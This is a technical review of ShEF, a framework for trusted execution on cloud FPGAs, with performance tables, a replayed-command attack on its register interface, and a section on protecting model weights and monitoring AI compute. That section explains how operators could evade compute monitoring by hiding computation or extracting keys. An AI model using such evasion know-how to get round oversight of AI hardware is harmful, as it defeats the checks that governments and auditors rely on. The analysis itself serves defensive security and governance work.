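Rewriting a chunk also creates an encryption problem. By default, the Shield uses AES in counter mode, which combines the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits generated from the key and a 12-byte initialization vector (IV). Two versions encrypted with the same key and IV use the same stream, so anyone who records both can cancel it out and see how the versions differ. To avoid reusing a stream across chunks, the Shield adds one to the IV for each successive chunk. A rewritten chunk also needs a new IV,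 but adding one would give it the next chunk's IV. Including the replay counter in the IV would help, but Zhao and colleagues describe the counter only as an input to the tag.

Neither the paper nor the repository's README explains how the Shield handles counter overflow or the IVs of rewritten chunks. A vendor should check the source code for both before using the Shield for memory that the accelerator rewrites.

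The published description implies another limit of the counters. They count only the Shield's own writes, but the host writes each new scan into memory. If the hospital uses one Data Encryption Key for many scans and they all go to the same address, the provider could apparently substitute yesterday's scan for today's or return yesterday's diagnosis. The hospital could prevent this by loading a new key for each scan, or the vendor could put a scan number inside the encrypted data and have the accelerator copy it into the result.

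### Tuning a storage server

The best-documented example of configuring a Shield is a storage server based on SDP, an earlier proposal for storage that complies with the EU's data protection law. SDP calls for a TEE on an FPGA in every storage node. The FPGA encrypts files with the user's key before they reach the disk, and with a connection key before they reach the application. The company that runs the service acts as IP Vendor.

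Zhao and colleagues built such an accelerator on F1 with two identical engine sets, one for the disk and one for the application. They read and wrote 1 MB files in 4 KB authentication blocks and compared the throughput with that of the same design without a Shield:

| AES engines per set | S-box copies per engine | Tag method | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | HMAC | 298% |
| 4 | 16 | HMAC | 297% |
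| 4 | 16 | PMAC | 59% |
| 8 | 16 | PMAC | 20% |
| 16 | 16 | PMAC | 20% |

The first configuration had four AES engines and one HMAC engine in each set. Speeding up AES made almost no difference because HMAC was the bottleneck. Replacing HMAC with PMAC removed most of the overhead, and doubling the number of engines brought the overhead down to 20%. Doubling them again used more of the chip without improving performance, so it makes sense to measure after each change.

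The 20% version reportedly uses 5.0% of the chip's lookup tables, 4.3% of its block RAM and 2.5% of its registers. The lookup table figure looks low, because adding up the published component sizes gives about 10% for two sets of eight AES and eight PMAC engines. The same method gives the right totals for the simpler accelerators in the paper. The 5.0% may refer to a smaller configuration.

### The other accelerators

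The Shield's effect on speed depends largely on how much an accelerator computes for each byte it fetches. Adding two lists of numbers takes almost no computation, and the Shield slowed it by up to 50% with 16 S-box copies. Matrix multiplication computes more per byte, and the Shield slowed it by at most 26%, even with only four copies.

Zhao and colleagues also tested five more realistic accelerators on F1. The running times below are relative to the same accelerator without a Shield, and each range covers both key lengths and both S-box settings. The area is for the largest Shield tested with each accelerator.

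| Accelerator | Memory use | Chunk size | Running time | Lookup tables | Block RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution (one neural-network layer) | Streams data in batches | 512 bytes | 1.20–1.35× | 11% | 2.9% |
| Digit recognition | Streams data without batches | 512 bytes | 1.85–3.15× | 3.3% | 0.71% |
| Affine transformation of images | Reads out of order, each address once | 64 bytes | 1.41–2.22× | 11% | 2.1% |
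| DNNWeaver | Streams weights, rewrites feature maps | 4 KB and 64 bytes | 3.20–3.83×; 2.31× with PMAC | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Bitcoin mining | Registers only | None | About 1× | 1.4% | 0% |

The convolution layer did well partly because it had 12 engine sets working in parallel, while digit recognition had three. DNNWeaver was the slowest because, like the storage server, it had to wait for HMAC. It couldn't request more weights until HMAC had processed the current 4 KB chunk. Using four PMAC engines for the weights cut its running time from 3.20 to 2.31 times the original. Smaller weight chunks might also have shortened the wait, but Zhao and colleagues don't report testing them.

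ShEF summarises the overhead as 0–122%, which is too favourable. The upper figure matches the overhead of the slowest affine transformation. The range leaves out DNNWeaver, whose lowest overhead was 131%, and the slower settings for digit recognition, which reached 215%. With the best setting for each accelerator, the range is 0–131%.

The paper's instructions for repeating the experiments give a second pair of running times for DNNWeaver, 5,073 microseconds with the Shield and 3,054 without it, a factor of 1.66. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why this differs from 2.31, and nobody can rerun the test on F1 now that the service has been retired. DNNWeaver is the closest of the five to the hospital's diagnostic network, so the hospital might plan for roughly twice the running time. This is only a rough guide, because the test used LeNet, a very small network for recognising digits.

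### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not which addresses the accelerator uses, or when. If those addresses depend on the scan, they can reveal something about the patient to the Shell. Larger chunks hide more of the pattern but waste bandwidth. With 4 KB chunks, for example, an observer can't tell which of 64 neighbouring 64-byte pieces the accelerator needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that vendors who need more protection could add an open-source module for oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which addresses a program uses. They did not measure its overhead, which is usually high.

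Power consumption can also leak information, including to other logic on the same chip. ShEF encrypts the bitstream to hide the circuit's structure, which current power attacks need to know in detail. It also provides a script that generates an "active fence", extra logic whose power use masks the accelerator's. Encryption is a weak defense for accelerators based on public designs, such as DNNWeaver, because an attacker can study the original. The fence may well work, but the paper contains no measurements of how much it hides or how much of the chip it occupies.

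The Shield's own cryptographic engines take the same time whatever the secret data, but the accelerator's running time remains the IP Vendor's responsibility.

### Mixed and repeated commands

The most recent criticism of the Shield, from El-Hadedy (2026) in *WADJET*, concerns its register interface. El-Hadedy points out that ShEF authenticates each register message separately and that its published description includes no counter for these messages. Untrusted software could then resend an old command or combine parts of two approved jobs, because each message would still have a valid tag. In the hospital's case, the host might take the scan's location from one patient's job and the result's location from another's, which would put a diagnosis in the wrong record.

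El-Hadedy tested this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs. Each job had 12 register writes. The model delivered the first few writes of one job and the rest of the other, trying all 11 possible switch points. In 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts, the simulated accelerator started an unapproved job. In the other 3,000, the switch came so late that the mixture was identical to an approved job. A counter that only had to increase did not help. A counter that had to increase by exactly one each time prevented the start, but by then the first writes had already reached the registers.

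The model applied the rule as ShEF's paper describes it. El-Hadedy did not test ShEF's code, which might contain a check that the paper leaves out. Still, the attack follows directly from checking messages one at a time, so it is up to anyone using the Shield to show that their version prevents it.

WADJET adds a gate to the FPGA's logic that accepts only complete jobs. A separate trusted board encrypts and tags a job's 12 register writes together with a sequence number. The gate checks the tag and confirms that the number is higher than any it has accepted, and only then writes the registers, with the start signal last. On a small Zynq-7020 chip running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 attempts to run an altered or already used job. El-Hadedy also proved by computer that the gate's release logic behaves correctly for every possible input,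 assuming that the cipher works.

| | WADJET gate | ShEF Shield for registers only |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 3,965 | 12,423 |
| Registers (flip-flops) | 6,685 | 7,432 |
| Time | 13 µs to start a job, against 3 µs without the gate | Almost no overhead for Bitcoin mining |
| Checks a whole job before starting | Yes | No |
| Can also protect data in memory | No | Yes, with added engine sets |

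The gate is smaller partly because it uses Ascon, a cipher designed for small devices, instead of AES and HMAC, and partly because it defends against a weaker attacker. WADJET excludes physical attacks and relies on trusted software to load the key and manage resets, whereas ShEF assumes the attacker controls the whole machine.

El-Hadedy presents the gate as an addition to systems like ShEF. A vendor might not need a separate gate, because the Shield lets vendors supply their own register logic. That logic could hold back every write until a complete job with a new sequence number arrives.

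## What ShEF offers for protecting model weights and governing AI compute

Zhao and colleagues built ShEF for people who rent FPGAs. Governance proposals do not appear to discuss it, so this section infers its relevance to model weights and AI compute from its design. ShEF's methods could help a developer run a valuable model on someone else's machines, but they are much less useful for checking what AI chips are doing.

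### Running a model on someone else's hardware

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer. A developer who uses another company's data centre therefore has the same problem with its weights as the hospital has with its scans. In ShEF's terms, the developer is the Data Owner and the other company is the cloud provider. The developer would send encrypted weights, and only a Shield on an attested FPGA could decrypt them. The developer would be safest if it were also the IP Vendor.

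Protecting the weights is harder when they and the inputs belong to different parties. ShEF's published protocol gives each Shield one Data Encryption Key, which the Data Owner holds. If the specialist company's weights were encrypted in memory with that key, the hospital could decrypt them, because it holds the key and rents the host. The company would need a second key for the weights, perhaps inside the encrypted bitstream. Zhao and colleagues allow several Shields in one design, but they do not describe an accelerator that combines secrets from two owners.

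*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes a similar arrangement for TEEs on CPUs and AI accelerators. In its reference design, the protected program (the enclave) fetches the encrypted weights and sends a key management service an attestation document containing a new public key. The service checks the document and returns the weight key, encrypted so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

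ShEF also releases keys only after attestation. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design uses a temporary key, which avoids the risk that ShEF's shared Shield key poses to old recordings. The enclave program in that design contains no secrets, so everyone involved can read its source code and check that the running program matches it. A ShEF bitstream contains a private key and must stay encrypted, which makes it harder for outsiders to inspect.

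RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed security levels meant to keep states from stealing the models whose theft would be most dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the top two levels as calling for a TEE protected against physical attacks, a weight key that never leaves the TEE, and audited, signed code. ShEF was designed with physical attacks in mind, but its Data Encryption Key comes from outside the chip, and Zhao and colleagues describe no procedure for independent audits of the accelerator.

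The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, worked with the start-up Mithril Security on a demonstration described in the institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). They packaged a model so that its owner could lease it to an untrusted borrower, who ran it in an enclave on the borrower's own Intel CPUs. Besides protecting the weights, the enclave reported how much the borrower used the model and let the owner switch the model off. The institute said the demonstration was not necessarily ready for use, because CPUs were too slow and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

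ShEF does not report usage or include an off-switch. The IP Vendor can withhold the bitstream key the next time the FPGA starts, but the protocol cannot end a session that is already running. A developer could add both features to the accelerator, for example by having the circuit count completed runs and stop unless it regularly receives a newly signed permit. The host could not remove these features without changing the bitstream, which would fail attestation.

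### What protected weights leave exposed

Even if the encryption works perfectly, a customer who leases the model can send it many questions and train a copy on its answers, or use it for harmful purposes without seeing the weights. Encryption on the host also does not protect copies elsewhere, such as a backup left unsecured at the developer's office.

Bugs in the trusted code could expose the weights directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about bugs in the enclave program and in the software it depends on, such as the Linux kernel and PyTorch. An attacker who controls the computers that build the enclave could also insert malicious code. An attacker could also run an old enclave with a known flaw if the key service still accepts it.

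An FPGA accelerator has an advantage here because the protected circuit needs no operating system. But a mistake in the circuit or the Security Kernel would be just as serious, and someone has to remove flawed kernels from the public list of approved kernels.

Model size is a more immediate obstacle. The largest models have up to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. At one byte each, a trillion parameters would fill the memory of 16 F1 chips, twice as many as the largest F1 machine had. Zhao and colleagues describe protection for one FPGA at a time, and the neural network they tested was tiny. ShEF might suit a small, specialised model like the hospital's, but it is not practical for serving a frontier model.

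### Checking what chips are doing

Governments might want to verify that a company is keeping to an agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs. ShEF's attestation report would show them that a genuine FPGA has loaded a particular design, but not how much computation the FPGA did, whose data it processed or why. A chip not enrolled in the scheme would send no reports, so its owner could use it freely.

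ShEF protects a customer from the machine's owner, whereas a compliance check has to detect rule-breaking by either the customer or the owner. Encrypting data to hide it from a dishonest host also hides it from an inspector.

A circuit that can run only one approved model could make attestation more informative, because proof that the chip has loaded that circuit would also be some evidence of how the chip is used. The inspector would still need to know what the circuit does. ShEF's attestation report contains only the hash of an encrypted bitstream, so the vendor would have to reveal the source and let the inspector rebuild the file.

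*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses four mechanisms that governments or auditors could use. The last two columns below are an assessment of ShEF against each.

| Mechanism | Purpose | What ShEF could contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Report the compute, data or methods used | Proof of which circuit is loaded | A measurement of the work done |
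| Verifiable cluster configuration | Show which chips work together, and perhaps limit their number | Proof of each chip's identity | Evidence of how chips are connected |
| Location verification | Show that exported chips have not been diverted | Proof of each chip's identity | Evidence of where the chip is |
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip from working without a licence | The vendor can withhold the key to a design | A way to block all other designs |

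Other TEEs also fail to ensure completeness, the property that the reports cover all the computation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines this problem for confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that protect a whole virtual computer. An inspector might verify one of these machines while the operator runs a second one without monitoring. Gloria Z wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and it does not necessarily represent the institute's views.

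Even small gaps in monitoring matter in a large data centre. Gloria Z considers one with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, the hidden portion would reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

ShEF does slightly better within one chip, because its Security Kernel controls what gets loaded onto the FPGA. But the attestation report has no hash of the Shell, so a provider could hide some computation in the Shell. Gloria Z suggests combining attestation with power and network measurements, surprise tests of what is in a GPU's memory, and rerunning randomly chosen workloads, though none of these is a settled solution yet.

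### Flexible guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware made for this purpose, called flexHEG. A "Guarantee Processor" would monitor an AI chip and check its work against agreed rules, such as a limit on training compute. A "Secure Enclosure" around the hardware would show signs of tampering or, in a stronger version, permanently disable the chip in response.

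In the version they propose for stronger guarantees, the Guarantee Processor sits directly in the path of the chip's data, much as the Shield does. It might replace the network card, which would avoid redesigning the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build the hardware into new AI chips and have those chips displace older ones in frontier development. Retrofitting would be faster, but an attacker could more easily disconnect the added part.

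ShEF's boot process might be useful for an early version of the Guarantee Processor. A developer could build the processor on an FPGA and use attestation to show every party which monitoring circuit it was running. This combination is untested and would still need the enclosure and a way to measure computation. But it seems a more promising use of ShEF in governance than running AI models on FPGAs.

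### Privacy and power

Hardware controls could give governments a new tool for surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed mechanisms could invade citizens' privacy, suppress legitimate activities and expose trade secrets. Licensing also concentrates power, because whoever issues the licences can shut down other people's chips.

Proponents reply that an inspector can check how software handles data without seeing the data. For example, Gloria Z suggests that a TEE could prove that every prompt passes through a safety filter without revealing the prompts. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues would limit the controls to frontier AI development and add rules on who can obtain information and act on it. Petrie and Aarne want open-source designs that outsiders can inspect for back doors, and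 updates that take effect only when enough of the agreed parties approve them.

The reply addresses concerns about privacy better than concerns about power. With open code, people can check that a monitor reports only a total, but the parties could still agree later to a more intrusive version. Requiring several approvals helps only if the parties are independent. The chip's manufacturer also has power, because anyone with its signing keys could forge attestation reports. Gloria Z considers this dependence on hardware vendors one of the hardest problems, and ShEF has it too because its Manufacturer creates every device key.

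### A security controller in front of the chip

Most large AI models run on GPUs or similar chips, whose circuits nobody can change after manufacture. A developer therefore can't build a Shield into a finished GPU, but can put a separate device in front of it.

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) built such a device from an Intel FPGA. Its security controller sits between the server's PCIe connection and an unmodified accelerator, and inspects every packet. It blocks packets from unauthorised senders. It decrypts model data and inputs before they reach the accelerator, encrypts the results on the way out, and checks that nobody has altered the data in either direction. Commands that aren't secret get only an integrity check, and harmless messages such as interrupts pass through. When a job ends, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory.

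Wang and colleagues tested five accelerators from three companies, including NVIDIA's A100 GPU, with language models such as Llama-2. The ccAI controller increased running time by 0.05% to 5.67%. This is far less than the Shield added to most of the accelerators tested with ShEF, but the Shield encrypts data whenever it moves between the accelerator and its memory, while the controller encrypts only traffic between the server and the accelerator. A language model can do a lot of computation on data already in the accelerator's memory, without adding to that traffic.

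ccAI has low overhead, but it also requires more trust than ShEF. It relies on a confidential virtual machine on the host CPU, because a GPU's driver and software libraries run there and handle unencrypted data. ShEF's host program only forwards encrypted messages, so it can run on an untrusted CPU. ccAI also assumes that the accelerator's firmware is trustworthy. Data travels unencrypted between the controller and the accelerator, so Wang and colleagues seal both in a case with pressure and temperature sensors. A remote user can check the sensor readings as part of attestation.

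### What NVIDIA's own protection covers in 2026

A developer with recent NVIDIA GPUs doesn't need an external controller. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing for its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Dell and SpaceXAI already use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises, the same task as in the Mithril demonstration.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it over PCIe. It has its own root of trust and attestation, but it also needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU. Coverage of several GPUs has grown with each generation:

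- On Hopper, one confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but the NVLink connections between them are unencrypted.
- Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well, for up to eight GPUs.
- The Vera Rubin NVL72 system puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them, and NVIDIA says that leading system builders have it in full-scale production.

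Protecting multiple GPUs raises a question similar to the one about ShEF's Shell. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a Blackwell system in which host software sets up the connections between GPUs before the customer's virtual machine starts, so the customer has to consider what a malicious host could do during this step.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes weights as encrypted there. *CloakLM* (2026) states that the hardware controls access to this memory but stores the weights unencrypted, because encrypting every access would be too slow. *CloakLM* is probably right, since it explains the design choice, while Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given and measured only performance. NVIDIA's product page says that GPU memory is protected,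 but not how.

Leaving this memory unencrypted is easier to justify on a GPU than on a cloud FPGA, because a GPU has no provider's Shell between its circuits and memory.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that protection on eight Blackwell GPUs slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. Poor software settings raised the inference slowdown to 30–40%. Encryption delays every instruction sent to the GPU, so software that sends many small ones slows down most. In training, the slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs.

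Given these figures, NVIDIA's system is much more practical than ShEF for large models. But ShEF has the advantage that anyone can study its Security Kernel and Shield. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's lack of transparency makes its protection hard for outsiders to evaluate. *OpenPcc* (2026) offers an open-source system for serving language models on commercial TEEs, but the underlying hardware is still proprietary.

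Confidential computing can also make governance harder. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in its full confidential mode because they could leak information about the data. An inspector might want those counters to measure how much computation a company has done.

### Attackers with physical access

Commercial TEEs mainly protect against hostile software. Their makers also try to stop simple physical attacks, but usually assume that locked cages and cameras will keep out more determined attackers. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's system should withstand devices that record PCIe or memory traffic, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from its threat model.

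In 2025, researchers broke server TEEs from Intel and AMD by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Some of these attacks exploited encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Gloria Z calls extracting keys this way "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state trying to evade a treaty, because the state would own the data centre.

These attacks also matter for GPUs, because the driver in the CPU's confidential virtual machine holds the keys that protect traffic to an NVIDIA GPU. An attacker who breaks into that virtual machine could read the weights on their way to the GPU without attacking the GPU, and ccAI has the same weakness.

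| | ShEF | ccAI | NVIDIA confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a TEE on the host CPU | No | Yes | Yes, for confidential virtual machines |
| Data in the accelerator's memory | Encrypted and tagged | Unencrypted, in a sealed case | Access-controlled, but unencrypted according to *CloakLM* |
| Physical attacks it should withstand | Any outside the chip's package | Attacks on the PCIe bus and tampering with the case | Basic ones |

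ShEF's threat model includes an attacker who records or changes everything on the memory bus. The host CPU never has the data key, so breaking a CPU TEE would gain the attacker nothing. This design is ShEF's most useful idea for protecting weights in a hostile data centre. It depends on the Shield never encrypting two versions of a chunk with the same key and IV, and the published description leaves open whether the Shield guarantees this. Nobody appears to have tested a ShEF system against a device that intercepts memory-bus traffic.

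An attacker who can extract keys from inside the FPGA's package would still defeat ShEF. A government with its own laboratories might be able to do this, so a treaty could not rely on ShEF alone. ShEF has no equivalent of the enclosure Petrie and Aarne propose, which would disable the chip before an attacker could reach its keys.
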